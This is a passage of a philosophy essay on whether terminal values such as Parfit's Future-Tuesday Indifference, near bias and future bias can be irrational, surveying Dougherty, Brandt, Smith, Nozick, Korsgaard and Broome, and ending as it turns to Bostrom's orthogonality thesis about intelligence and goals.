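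Even the right definition of "irrational" may not settle how to live. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), written for a meeting of the American Philosophical Association, argues that people who know what they ought to do by each of two rival standards must still decide which standard to consult, so there is a gap between what one ought to do, in any sense of "ought", and what to do. Likewise, someone who knew that Petra was irrational in Parfit's sense and rational in the narrower one could still wonder whether to care about pain on their own Tuesdays. Parfit would say that the pain itself gives them a reason to care, and that they need no further fact about the word "irrational".

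Calling Petra irrational also affects what people expect of her, because they often assume that an irrational person would notice her error if she thought harder. That is fair if she has contradicted herself or misread a clinical trial. But if Petra's only fault is substantive, she could check her reasoning for years and find nothing to correct.

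## Whether preferring one time to another is always arbitrary

Parfit objected that a pain on a Tuesday is just like the same pain on a Wednesday, so the date gives Petra no reason to care about it less. But most people care about when their pains happen. They would rather have a pain next year than tomorrow, and would rather it were over than still to come. If Petra is irrational because she lets timing matter, perhaps they are too.

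The complaint relies on the arbitrariness principle. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Time Biases*, a review of a book by the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, quotes her version: a prudentially rational agent's preferences are "insensitive to arbitrary differences". This leaves open which differences are arbitrary, so a critic must also claim that differences in timing are. Henry Sidgwick made that claim in a passage that Sullivan (2014) quotes with approval in *Featured Philosop-her*. He denied that it is reasonable to care more about what we experience at one moment merely because that moment comes before another.

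Philosophers use three terms for people's attitudes to time:

- **Near bias:** preferring good experiences to come sooner and bad ones later, just because of how far off they are.
- **Future bias:** preferring good experiences to be still to come and bad ones to be over.
- **Temporal neutrality:** being indifferent, other things being equal, to where an experience stands in relation to the present.

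Someone who eats her dessert today because it may go off by tomorrow isn't near-biased, since she cares about the dessert's condition and not its timing. A temporally neutral person can also care about the order of events. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, notes that such a person may think it better to begin life in disgrace and end it in honour than the reverse.

Petra is temporally neutral by this definition, because she gives no weight to a given Tuesday whether it is tomorrow, today or long past. Her attitude and the ordinary biases therefore depart in different ways from the broader idea that timing never matters.

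### Near bias

Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, imagined a man called Proximus who cares more about his nearer future just because it is nearer. He often postpones a pain even though he knows it will be much worse later. He thinks clearly and doesn't regret his bias.

People with near bias often change their minds as an event approaches. In Parfit's example, he decides that in five minutes he will wrench a plaster off his leg, preferring a moment's agony to the long discomfort of easing it off. When the five minutes are up, he eases it off. This happens because most people discount the next few minutes or days more steeply than the same stretch of time further away.

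A near-biased person who discounts at a constant rate never changes her mind in this way. Suppose Nora halves the weight of a pain for each year of delay. She prefers a pain of 15 in two years, which she counts as 3.75, to a pain of 10 in one year, which she counts as 5. A year later she counts them as 7.5 and 10, and still prefers the larger pain. Nobody can exploit her by waiting for her to reverse her choice, so a critic has to object on other grounds, such as the arbitrariness principle.

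In Parfit's view, the best argument against both Nora and Proximus is that delaying a pain doesn't make it hurt any less. But he pointed out that an egoist, who cares only about his own interests, can't use this argument, because a pain also hurts no less when somebody else feels it. If the egoist says that it matters who feels a pain, Proximus can ask why it shouldn't also matter when it is felt. The egoist can answer that differences between people are unlike differences between times, but that alone doesn't show that only one of them is arbitrary.

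Some philosophers also question the principle itself. Craig Callender challenged it while defending people who discount at a changing rate. *Arbitrariness arguments against temporal discounting* (Smartt, 2021) gives two reasons to resist his challenge.

### The past and future operations

Future bias is harder to criticise, as Parfit showed with a case about surgery. A patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he has had his operation. The operation is safe but very painful, it has to be done without an anaesthetic, and afterwards the staff give each patient a drug that makes him forget it. The nurse has mixed up two patients' records, and knows only that either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or he will have a one-hour operation later today. In the patient's place, Parfit would hope that he had already suffered for ten hours, and he thought most people would hope the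 same, though it would mean nine more hours of pain in their lives.

The amnesia makes the comparison fair because the patient can't remember yesterday's pain, just as he can't remember pain still to come, but he can imagine how awful either would be. Parfit also gave a version in which the patient remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and the pain is over, or he suffered for two hours and has one more to come. Parfit would again prefer the first, even though it involves more pain in total.

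Experiments partly confirm his guess. According to *Bias Towards the Future*, a survey of the debate, Greene and colleagues found that most people would prefer ten bad events in their past to one in their future. For good events, most preferred ten in the past to one in the future, though in a later study most preferred one in the future to two in the past. Lee and colleagues asked people which of two individuals they would rather be, and about half the adults gave up their preference for past pain when there was more of it. The survey suggests this may be because the wording led people to judge the two lives from outside, or because they assumed the individuals would remember their pain.

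A strict neutralist has to say it is irrational to prefer the ten hours. Chappell tried to soften this in a blog post, *Temporal Neutrality* (2007), by distinguishing preferences from feelings. A person can be relieved that an ordeal is over, or excited as the lights go down in a theatre, without wanting a worse life overall. A reader commented that if praying to God could change things, he would be tempted to have the larger pain in his past. Chappell thought this choice would be irrational. In *Preferring Pains to be Past* (2007), he wondered what the preference amounts to beyond relief, since nobody can act on it. Dougherty answers that people have many preferences they can't act on, such as preferring that the First World War had never happened.

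### Dougherty's pain pump

Dougherty (2011) argues in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* that future bias can affect what people do if they are also averse to risk. A risk-averse person will accept a slightly worse average result to bring the good and bad outcomes closer together. For example, she might trade a lottery ticket with equal chances of $20 and $0 for one with equal chances of $10.50 and $8.50, though its average payout is 50 cents lower.

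Suppose Clara is risk-averse and gives no weight to past pain. On Monday she enters a hospital for one of two courses of surgery, which she thinks equally likely. The early course involves four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday, while the late course involves three painful hours on Thursday. She will not remember any operation for several days afterwards, but she always knows the date and which pills the hospital will offer.

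1. On Monday, Clara faces either 300 minutes of pain or 180. The hospital offers her a pill called Help Early, which shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthens it by 31 if she is on the late one. She would then face 271 minutes or 211. Her average pain would rise from 240 minutes to 241, but the gap between the outcomes would shrink from 120 minutes to 60. She takes the pill.
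2. On Wednesday, she doesn't know whether she has had an operation. If she is on the early course, she has only 31 minutes of pain left. If she is on the late course, she has 211. The early course was the bad outcome on Monday, but it is now the good one.
3. The hospital offers her Help Late, which adds 30 minutes to Thursday's pain on the early course and removes 30 on the late one. This would leave her with 61 minutes or 181. Her average remaining pain would stay at 121 minutes, while the gap would fall from 180 minutes to 120. She takes this pill too.

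| Pills taken | Total pain on the early course | Total pain on the late course |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Help Early only | 271 minutes | 211 minutes |
| Help Late only | 330 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Both | 301 minutes | 181 minutes |

Whichever course she is on, Clara suffers one more minute of pain than if she had refused both pills, and she gains nothing. Dougherty calls her a "pain pump".

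She takes both pills even if she foresees her later choice. If she knows on Monday that she will take Help Late, she faces 330 minutes or 150, and Help Early would change this to 301 or 181. That narrows the gap by an hour and adds one minute on average, so she still takes it. If she had refused Help Early, she would have 60 or 180 minutes left on Wednesday, and Help Late would change this to 90 or 150, so she would still take Help Late. She would always rather take neither pill than both, but she never gets to choose between those options in a single decision.

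Clara could escape if she could bind herself on Monday to refuse the pill on Wednesday. Dougherty replies that if this defends Clara, it also defends people with cyclic preferences, who could likewise bind themselves to refuse the dealer's later trades. He also distinguishes Clara from someone who changes her mind, such as a young liberal who becomes a conservative in middle age. The conservative no longer endorses her old views, whereas Clara thinks on both days that it is right to want pain to be over.

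Dougherty hesitantly concludes that future bias is irrational. He admits this is very hard to believe, since it would require a patient not to care whether her root canal was already over or about to start. Someone could instead conclude that Clara's risk aversion is irrational. *Bias Towards the Future* notes that the usual defence of risk aversion is that losing money hurts more the less one has left. That defence doesn't apply to Clara if each minute of pain is equally bad.

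*Can we turn people into pain pumps?* (2023) accepts that the combination is irrational but denies that this shows either attitude is irrational on its own. This seems right, since each of Ruth's cyclic preferences about the paintings would also be harmless by itself.

Dougherty's later argument doesn't depend on risk aversion. In it, Victoria counts five past hours of pain or pleasure as equal to one future hour. On Saturday, she decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be a fair sacrifice. By the end of Sunday's shift, she counts those past hours as only one. By Saturday's standard she has done a fifth of her share, so she has a reason to carry on. This is absurd, but Victoria could avoid it by measuring her sacrifice as it looked before she made it. To show that her bias is irrational, Dougherty has to show that Victoria cannot rationally use one measure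 to decide what is fair and another to decide what to hope for.

### Whether anyone can assess future bias

Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, argues that both sides are wrong, because future-biased preferences are neither rational nor irrational. She imagines a magician who offers someone either a wonderful holiday in her past or a merely pleasant one in her future. Most people would choose the future holiday. Phillips's argument is roughly this:

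1. We can assess a preference as rational or irrational only if the person could adequately represent both options and compare their value to her on that basis.
2. To represent how pleasant or painful an experience is, she has to imagine it from the inside, and so as happening now.
3. To have a future-biased preference, she has to represent one of the experiences as past.
4. She can't coherently represent the same experience as both present and past.

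Phillips considers three ways someone might try to compare the holidays. The person could compare the two whole lives, but then neither holiday would be past or future. She could stay at her actual position in time, but her actual past contains no wonderful holiday. Or she could imagine having already had it, but then she would probably be imagining a pleasant memory, whereas the magician offered her the holiday itself, which she might not even remember.

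The argument's weak point is its assumption that a single act of imagination must represent the whole option. The patient in the operations case can imagine ten hours of surgery from the inside and also believe that they happened yesterday. Phillips would say that he switches between two representations and never represents the whole option at once. But people often judge things in stages, and it is unclear why a preference formed this way should be beyond criticism. Phillips admits that the best response may be to reject her condition on adequate representation.

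Phillips's view wouldn't protect Petra from criticism in any case. Phillips thinks we can still criticize near bias because we can define it by what people do when both options are available. Petra also acts on her preference, by booking her painful appointments for Tuesdays.

### What separates these biases from Tuesday indifference

Near bias and future bias are common, while nobody is known to have Petra's attitude. This is some evidence that the two biases are justified, because people may share an attitude when they are all responding to a good reason. But Parfit pointed out that an evolutionary explanation weakens this evidence. Animals have less time to prevent a close danger and can do nothing about the past, so evolution would probably have given them both biases whether or not the biases were justified. This doesn't show that the biases are mistaken, but it means that their being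 common is only weak evidence for them.

The biases may also be useful, but whether an attitude is useful doesn't determine whether it is rational. Parfit thought that people would be happier without future bias, because in old age they could enjoy looking back on their lives as much as they once enjoyed looking forward. He didn't think this showed that the bias was irrational. Grief, for example, isn't irrational just because it makes people unhappy.

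A better defence would identify a real difference between the times. Latham, Miller and colleagues report in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* (2024) that philosophers typically reject near bias, while many accept future bias because they see an important asymmetry between past and future. If time really passes, for instance, a future pain is getting closer and a past one is over for good. Parfit imagined a man called Timeless who is just as gloomy to learn that he suffered for ten hours yesterday as to learn that he will suffer for ten hours today. Most people would think Timeless was making a mistake, but it is hard to explain the mistake without just repeating that the pain is past.

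Parfit raised a further difficulty with the case of an exile who hears that his dying mother faces months of terrible pain, then learns the next day that she has already suffered it and died. If past pain doesn't matter, the exile should be greatly relieved, but Parfit thought he would be almost as distressed as before. The case may be less typical than Parfit supposed, since Latham and colleagues report that recent experiments found no difference between people's time preferences for themselves and for others. Still, if the exile's distress is reasonable, a pain can matter to someone after it is over.

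Once a pain is over, at least nobody has to go through it any more. Petra has no comparable defence, because when a Tuesday begins and ends depends on clocks and conventions.

### Who can condemn Petra and excuse everyone else

Subjectivists can't say that we have a reason, independent of what anyone wants, to care less about a pain because it is past. They can say that most people want their pains to be over, and that these desires give those people reasons. But then Petra's desires seem to give her reasons in the same way. For a subjectivist who counts only present motivating desires, it makes no difference how common a desire is or whether it evolved.

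If Sobel's Reasons Transfer Principle means that a later reason gives someone an equally strong reason now, Proximus and Nora are wrong to discount their later pains. The principle doesn't transfer reasons forward from the past, so it doesn't count against future bias. A subjectivist who accepts it can therefore condemn near bias and permit future bias without claiming that time passes. Whether this subjectivist can also condemn Petra still depends on whether Petra's dislike can give her a reason even though it never moves her to act.

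Subjectivists can also appeal to consistency, but this counts against the wrong people. Clara and the man with the plaster have preferences that conflict over time, and Petra doesn't.

An objectivist who condemns Petra because timing can never matter must also condemn Proximus and the patient who hopes he has already had his ten hours of pain. If she condemns Petra only because the day of the week doesn't matter, she can excuse them, but she then replaces the general principle with a judgement about one particular difference. She also has to explain why a pain's being past matters when its date doesn't.

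She can't excuse future bias by saying it is milder than Petra's attitude. The worst suffering Parfit could remember lasted three days in 1979, and he reported that thinking about it didn't distress him at all.

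## Criticism of terminal values that does not assume objective reasons

An objectivist who condemns Petra has to claim that the date of a pain gives nobody a reason to care less about it. Several philosophers have tried to criticise terminal values without such claims. They examine the agent's own attitudes, asking for instance whether a desire would survive better information or whether it fits with her other desires. If Petra failed such a test, a critic could call her irrational without first settling where reasons come from.

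Even followers of Hume can criticise a terminal value for its effects. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, gives the example of a desire to watch the late show every night, which gets in the way of more important things. The viewer may have good reason to get rid of it, even if she wants to watch the show for its own sake. But on the "Neo-Humean" view that Hubin defends, the desire still counts in favour of switching on the television for as long as she has it. He calls a desire "rationally impotent" if it doesn't count at all in favour of acting on it. Leaving aside desires that are logically impossible to satisfy, he thinks no terminal value is rationally impotent.

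Petra has little to fear from criticism by effects, since her Tuesday pains cost her nothing that she gives any weight to.

### Brandt: whether a desire would survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire irrational if it would not survive cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly pictures the available facts that bear on the desire, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. In Hubin's example, someone who wants children would picture the dirty nappies, the sleepless nights and the endless squabbles, though Hubin adds that there are also considerations in favour of having children. According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the facts come from the science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. Nobody tells the person what is good, and Brandt called the process "value-free reflection".

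Petra already knows that her Tuesday pains hurt as much as any others, so the therapy would have to work by making this fact more vivid. But every painful Tuesday she feels the pain more vividly than she could imagine it, and she still gives it no weight, so imagining it probably won't change her mind. The therapy is more likely to work on Parfit's man, because he does care about his Tuesday pains when they come. If on Friday he could imagine next Tuesday's agony as vividly as he will feel it, he might well start caring about it in advance. So he may fail Brandt's test, while Petra probably passes.

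Hubin objects that Brandt asked whether a desire *would* survive the facts, rather than whether it *should*. He imagines an investor who wants to buy shares in Megamotors, not knowing that the price is about to crash. She would lose this desire if she knew, and she ought not to buy the shares, but this is because she wants to make money and the shares are a bad means to that. Losing a desire proves much less when the desire serves no further end. A man who wants tripe for dinner might lose his appetite if he kept picturing where tripe comes from, and a woman might not want to spend her life with someone if she knew every thought he had ever had. These reactions may only show that the man is squeamish and the woman insecure. Hubin adds that vivid awareness of the facts might even cause an electrochemical change in the brain that destroyed all of a person's desires, which would not show whether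 those desires had been rational.

The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a similar objection in *Moral Motivation*, a blog post based on one of his books. Vividly imagining a famine might move someone to donate, and it seems plausible that he had a reason to donate all along. But a squeamish patient who vividly imagines surgery might refuse an operation he needs, and he would do better to stop imagining it. Huemer explains the difference by saying that helping the poor is objectively good and avoiding the surgery is objectively bad. A Humean can explain the surgery case by the patient's desire to be healthy, but the famine case is harder to explain if the donor previously wanted nothing that his donation would serve.

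The same difficulty would arise if the therapy did work on Petra. To call the change in her a correction, we would have to judge that Tuesday's pain had been worth caring about before the therapy.

Brandt also tried to explain why people should care whether their desires pass his test. According to Hubin, he argued that irrational desires cause people a kind of inner dissonance and tend to make them worse off. Brandt admitted that this argument doesn't work on someone who doesn't care about happiness or about avoiding dissonance. Petra does care about her happiness on six days of the week, but her attitude to the seventh rarely makes the other six worse and often makes them better.

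### Whether a desire has to be intelligible

Another complaint about Petra is that we can't make sense of what she wants. The philosopher Richard Norman used intelligibility as a test of rational desire, with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. Wanting a saucer of mud is unintelligible until we learn that the person enjoys the smell, say, or likes the feeling of owning something.

Hubin distinguishes two senses in which a desire might be unintelligible. In the first, we don't understand the person sympathetically. He imagines a woman called Scarlet who always wants to have her saucer of mud with her. We would understand her if she told us that the mud came from her family's land and reminded her of it. But if she simply wants to hold the mud, she seems to have a reason to hold it whether or not anyone else understands. In the second sense, a desire is unintelligible if the person can give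 no further reason for it. Hubin argues that all terminal values are unintelligible in this sense, including the desire to avoid pain. Biology explains why that desire is so common, but explaining what causes a desire doesn't justify it.

Petra fails the test if it requires our sympathy, but it is hard to see why that should make her irrational. If the test requires a further reason, everyone fails. Parfit would say that what pain is like gives us a reason to avoid it, but this is an objective reason, and the test was supposed to avoid assuming such reasons.

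### Smith: whether a desire fits a unified set

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith held that a person has a reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. By this he meant that she has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes trying to justify her desires systematically. Suppose Joan wants her sister, a neighbour and a colleague to recover from pneumonia. A general concern for sick people would explain and support all three desires. If she noticed that she didn't care about left-handed patients, her indifference would not fit that general concern, and she might drop it. Smith thought that a set of desires is rationally preferable if it is more coherent and unified in this way.

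Petra seems to fail this test. She wants to avoid pain on every day except Tuesday. A general aversion to pain would explain her desires about those six days, but it would also apply to Tuesdays. This is roughly what Smith had in mind when he told Parfit that Tuesday indifference makes a person's desires less unified.

But a general desire to avoid pain on every day except Tuesday fits Petra's attitudes even better, because it accounts for all of them. If this sounds less unified than an aversion to pain, that is only because English has no short word for pain on the other six days. Suppose people in Petra's town called it "tain". She could then say that she is averse to tain, and would find it odd that we also mind pain that isn't tain. (The philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word, "grue", to raise a similar problem about which predictions our evidence supports.) Most of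 us think that pain is what matters and that tain is an artificial category. We may be right, but that is a judgement about what is worth caring about, and Smith's test counts against Petra only if we assume it.

Hubin raises a related problem for anyone who calls Tuesday indifference arbitrary. He says that whether a pain is mine or yours may be arbitrary from a moral point of view, but not from the point of view of my own interests. A critic of Petra therefore has to specify a point of view from which her exception is arbitrary, and then show that reason requires Petra to adopt it.

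It is also unclear why people should want their desires to be unified. Huemer argues that consistency matters for beliefs because beliefs aim at truth and inconsistent beliefs can't all be true. Desires don't aim at truth, and a desire isn't defective just because it will go unsatisfied. His desire for an end to human suffering, for instance, isn't defective even though it is extremely unlikely to be satisfied. This may go too far, since someone whose desires conflict will leave some of them unsatisfied whatever she does, and she has an instrumental reason to care about that. But Petra's desires don't conflict, and unifying them in Smith's way wouldn't get her any more of what she wants.

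Smith also thought that people have reasons only if all fully rational agents would want the same things to be done in the same circumstances. Street's ideally coherent eccentrics challenge this, because they seem to show that coherent people could go on wanting different things forever. If Petra is one of them, Smith's theory implies that neither she nor anyone else has a reason to prevent Tuesday's pain, rather than that she is irrational.

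### Nozick's further conditions

Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), tried to go a little further than Hume without listing which ends are good. He started with the axioms of expected utility theory and proposed several other conditions on rational preferences, including these:

- **Preferences about preferences:** the person doesn't have preferences that she would prefer not to have.
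- **Preconditions of choice:** other things being equal, she wants whatever she needs in order to have preferences and act on them, such as being alive and able to think.
- **Feasibility:** she doesn't desire what she knows to be impossible. She might prefer flying unaided to walking, but it would be irrational to have flying unaided as a desire that guides her plans.
- **Origin:** she arrived at the preference by a process that tends to produce preferences meeting the other conditions.

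Petra satisfies the axioms and can also satisfy the first three of these conditions. She doesn't want to be rid of her indifference, and nothing she wants is impossible. Severe pain can stop people thinking clearly, so if she has to make a decision on a Tuesday that will affect her Wednesday, the condition about choice gives her a reason to take a painkiller first, though only for the sake of Wednesday.

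Parfit's man may fail the condition about preferences. On a Monday, he would prefer not to have the concern for Tuesday's pain that he is about to acquire, because it will upset his plans.

Whether Petra meets the condition about origin depends on her history, which the example doesn't specify. If a hypnotist gave her the attitude, by a method that could as easily have given her a set of cyclic preferences, she fails. If she acquired it from parents who had the same attitude and were otherwise sensible, she may pass. But an ordinary dislike of pain would also fail if it came from the hypnotist, so failing this condition wouldn't mean anything was wrong with what Petra cares about.

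Nozick's conditions rule out some terminal values. A person who met them all couldn't want to lose her mind for its own sake, unless she wanted something else even more. But she could still be indifferent to pain that left her mind working.

### Korsgaard: whether means matter if no ends are required

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) argues that the instrumental principle, which requires people to take the means to their ends, applies only if other principles direct them to adopt certain ends. The abstract calls it "incoherent" to hold that the instrumental principle is the only requirement of practical reason.

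We can reconstruct an argument for this with the example of a man who says he wants his toothache cured but never rings the dentist:

1. If something is a requirement, a person must be able to fail to meet it.
2. The man fails to take the means to his end only if the cure is still his end while he leaves the phone alone.
3. Suppose that his end is simply whatever he wants most, and that people always do what they expect will best satisfy their desires. If he doesn't ring, he must want to avoid the dentist more than he wants the cure. The cure is then no longer his end, and he hasn't failed.
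4. The same is true of everyone else, so on this supposition nobody can fail to take the means, and there is no requirement to take them.
5. For failure to be possible, the cure must have a claim on the man that doesn't vanish whenever some other desire is stronger. He must have reason to pursue it, even at the moments when he would prefer not to.
6. A norm about ends has to explain why he has this reason. So the norm about means depends on a norm about ends.

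A Humean can reject the third step. Neil Sinhababu does this in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, which answers Korsgaard's charge that Humean views make irrational action impossible. He distinguishes a desire's strength as a lasting disposition from the motivational force it produces at a given moment. The man's lasting desire for a cure may be stronger than his dislike of dentists, but as he reaches for the phone, the thought of the drill may have more force. If so, he acts against what he wants most, and the Humean can call him irrational without claiming he ought to want healthy teeth.

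She could also accept the conclusion and offer a norm about ends with very little content. One such norm is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Desire-Based Theory, under which people ought to do what would best satisfy their strongest present intrinsic desires. This explains why there is a reason to pursue an end, and therefore to take the means. But the norm applies to all desires alike, so it implies that Petra ought to refuse the anaesthetic and save the money. Objectivists will reject it, which takes us back to the dispute about where reasons come from.

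She could also give up the requirement. In *Against All Reason*, Finlay (2023) reads Hume as recognising no practical reason beyond theoretical reason in the service of desire. A Humean of this kind must accept that the man on the windowsill of his burning hotel violates no requirement of reason. Many people will find that harder to believe than anything she says about Petra.

Even if Korsgaard is right that some ends are required, avoiding pain on Tuesdays may not be one of them. She thinks the norms for choosing means and the norms of morality both come from the agent's autonomy, a view she takes from Kant. Kant held that everyone has a duty to adopt two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others. He left out a person's own happiness because he thought everyone inevitably wants it. Petra could improve her talents and be kind to other people and still refuse the anaesthetic.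 A Kantian who thought her irrational would need a separate argument that her own pain matters on every day.

### Broome: whether consistency is enough

John Broome tried to show that Humeans can't stop at norms of consistency. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own. Moderate Humeans add that some preferences are irrational in combination, for instance when they form a cycle, while extreme Humeans deny this. Most decision theorists who think that Petra is rational and Ruth isn't are moderate Humeans.

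In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) reconstructs Broome's example of Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, but he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences seem to form a cycle like Ruth's.

Maurice replies that we have described his options badly. If he turned down mountaineering to stay at home, he would look like a coward. If he turned down Rome to stay at home, he wouldn't. He therefore regards these as two different outcomes:

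| Choice | What Maurice picks | With three outcomes | With four outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Home over Rome | Home after refusing Rome, over Rome |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Rome over mountaineering | Rome over mountaineering |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | Mountaineering over home | Mountaineering over home after refusing mountaineering |

With four outcomes, he has a single consistent ranking: home after refusing Rome, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home after refusing mountaineering.

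Sometimes this kind of redescription is plainly right. Mamou repeats an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, politely takes the small one. These choices aren't irrational, because taking the big apple is rude only when it leaves the host with the small one.

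The trouble is that anyone can do the same. Ruth prefers painting A to B, B to C, and C to A. She can label each painting with the one she could have had instead:

- She prefers A, when she could have had B, to B, when she could have had A.
- She prefers B, when she could have had C, to C, when she could have had B.
- She prefers C, when she could have had A, to A, when she could have had C.

There are now six outcomes, and each appears in only one of the three preferences, so the preferences can't form a cycle. The method works for any number of options, so if people may label outcomes however they like, no set of choices between pairs of options can violate transitivity.

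Ruth can even answer the dealer who took £30 from her, who says that she paid to get back the painting she started with. She can say that she now has a painting she chose over B, which is a different outcome from having a painting she merely happened to own. The dealer can insist that she gained nothing only if he assumes that this difference doesn't matter.

Broome considered two ways to stop the relabelling:

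- **A principle of individuation:** two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- **A requirement of indifference:** people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but they must be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference makes it rational to prefer one.

Under either rule, we can call Ruth irrational if it isn't rational to care which painting she turned down. But a Humean can't accept either rule, because both imply that some preferences are irrational whatever else the person prefers. In a passage that Mamou quotes, Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

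### Humean replies to Broome

The philosopher James Dreier replied that the rationality of Maurice's preferences depends on whether Maurice himself cares about the difference. We can ask him whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because of how that choice would reflect on him. If so, his preferences are rational. They are irrational if he hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care about any such difference. On this view, transitivity still rules out some preferences, and nobody has to say which differences are worth caring about.

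Dreier proposed to test this with an imaginary choice. On his test, Maurice is rational if he would rather be at home, having refused Rome, than go mountaineering. Mamou objects that the test gives the wrong result for Mauricette, an imagined woman who makes the same choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing and likes Rome, but she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She would rather ski than be at home, whatever she had turned down, so she fails the test although her choices make sense. Dreier could ask about every such comparison, but then people would need preferences about a great many choices they could never face before they could count as rational.

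Mamou still thinks that moderate Humeanism survives. Decision theory assumes that the description of a choice includes everything the agent considers relevant, and it doesn't judge whether the agent is right about that. He concludes that we need a further theory of how people represent their options. Schwarz treats utility in a similar way in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. In his example, Emily is indifferent between a red mug and a blue one and buys the red one, then refuses an offer of £1 to swap. She looks inconsistent if her utilities depend only on which mug she has. But if she also cares about not giving up things she owns, her utility function should include that.

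The Humean reply works only if what Maurice cares about is more than a matter of what he would choose. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, adopts a definition common in economics, on which preferring A to B means that one would choose A if one had the choice. On that definition, it is hard to say what Maurice's imaginary preference is. He can't choose between going mountaineering and staying home having refused Rome, because if he refused mountaineering, he would be staying home having refused mountaineering. A Humean therefore needs a richer psychology, which includes feelings such as Maurice's embarrassment at the thought of being a coward. This seems a reasonable requirement, since people do have such feelings. But then she can no longer infer people's preferences from their choices alone and treat the result as a theory of consistency.

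### Pain on a Tuesday and pain on a Wednesday as different outcomes

Petra has no cycle to remove, but her consistency also depends on how we describe her outcomes. Suppose we describe them only by how much they hurt. Offered a pain of 100 on Tuesday or a pain of 1 on Wednesday, she chooses the pain of 100. Offered a pain of 100 or a pain of 1, both on Wednesday, she chooses the pain of 1. She then seems to prefer each of the two pains to the other. The contradiction disappears once we include the day:

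100 on Tuesday ≻ 1 on Wednesday ≻ 100 on Wednesday,

where "≻" means "is preferred to". Petra satisfied the four axioms earlier only because her outcomes were dated.

Suppose that the day a pain occurs can't make it rational to prefer one pain to another. On Broome's principle of individuation, a pain of 100 on Tuesday and a pain of 100 on Wednesday are then the same outcome, so Petra both prefers that outcome to a pain of 1 and prefers a pain of 1 to that outcome. On his requirement of indifference, they are different outcomes and she has to be indifferent between them, but she prefers the one on Tuesday. So she is irrational under either rule.

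Calling Petra inconsistent on these grounds assumes that the day can't matter, which Parfit asserted and subjectivists deny. Broome's argument doesn't establish that assumption. It shows at most that reason must limit which differences people may care about, and it leaves open whether they may care about the day of the week.

The argument can still persuade someone who thought that Petra was fine because she was consistent and that Ruth was irrational because she wasn't. If Broome is right, that person has already judged that which painting Ruth turned down isn't worth caring about. They can't then dismiss the complaint about Tuesdays merely because it is also a judgement about what is worth caring about. They could hold that Ruth's difference is trivial and Petra's is important, but they would have to defend that view on its merits.

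The Humean reply is easier to apply to Petra than to Maurice. We need only ask whether she cares which day a pain falls on, and she does. We can also confirm this by watching her choose between the same pain on two different days, since she could really face that choice.

### Where judgements about ends enter

| Test | Does Petra pass? | Judgement about ends that her critic needs |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Probably | None to run the test, but one to treat a changed desire as a corrected one |
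| Norman | Not if she needs our sympathy | That a desire nobody else can share gives her no reason to act |
| Smith | Only if her exception counts as unified | That pain matters, and not just pain on certain days |
| Nozick | Yes, unless her attitude has a bad origin | None |
| Korsgaard | Depends on which ends are required | That avoiding one's own pain is a required end |
| Broome | Only if the day can justify a preference | That it can't |

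Broome and Korsgaard both argue openly that some norm must limit people's ends or preferences. Smith's test also relies on a normative judgement, but it is easier to miss because the word "unified" seems only to describe how desires are arranged.

We can bring it out by replacing Tuesday with a distinction that more people accept. Clara gives no weight to pain once it is over, and an egoist gives no weight to anyone's pain but his own. A general aversion to pain would be more unified than Clara's attitude, the egoist's or Petra's, so a critic who relies on unity alone should object to all three. If she objects only to Petra's, she must think that the difference between past and future, or between oneself and others, is worth caring about in a way that the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday isn't.

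## What "intelligence" means in the claim that any goal can go with it

Petra plans well. She can predict which operation will hurt more, compare two dentists' prices, and arrange her week to get what she wants. Whatever we think of her attitude to Tuesdays, it doesn't make her stupid. In 2012 Bostrom made a similar claim about machines, called the orthogonality thesis. He pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and argued that nearly every point on it stands for an agent that could exist. If the thesis is true, a superintelligent system, far more capable than people in almost every field, could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on one island or making as many paperclips as possible.

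Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself. Armstrong goes further in *General Purpose Intelligence* and calls the thesis false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that the agent would need, say, twenty years to check what it was trying to do. Petra's goal fits on one line and doesn't mention her intelligence, so neither exclusion affects it.

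According to a commenter on the forum post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, the thesis was meant to refute a belief that surprisingly many people used to hold, that a smarter AI would necessarily be good because it would be clever enough to work out what was right. Bostrom thought people expect too much similarity between minds because the only examples they know well are human. An intelligent alien might well care about food, injury or its offspring because it would have evolved, but an AI need not care about any of these for its own sake.

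### Why Bostrom avoided the word "rationality"

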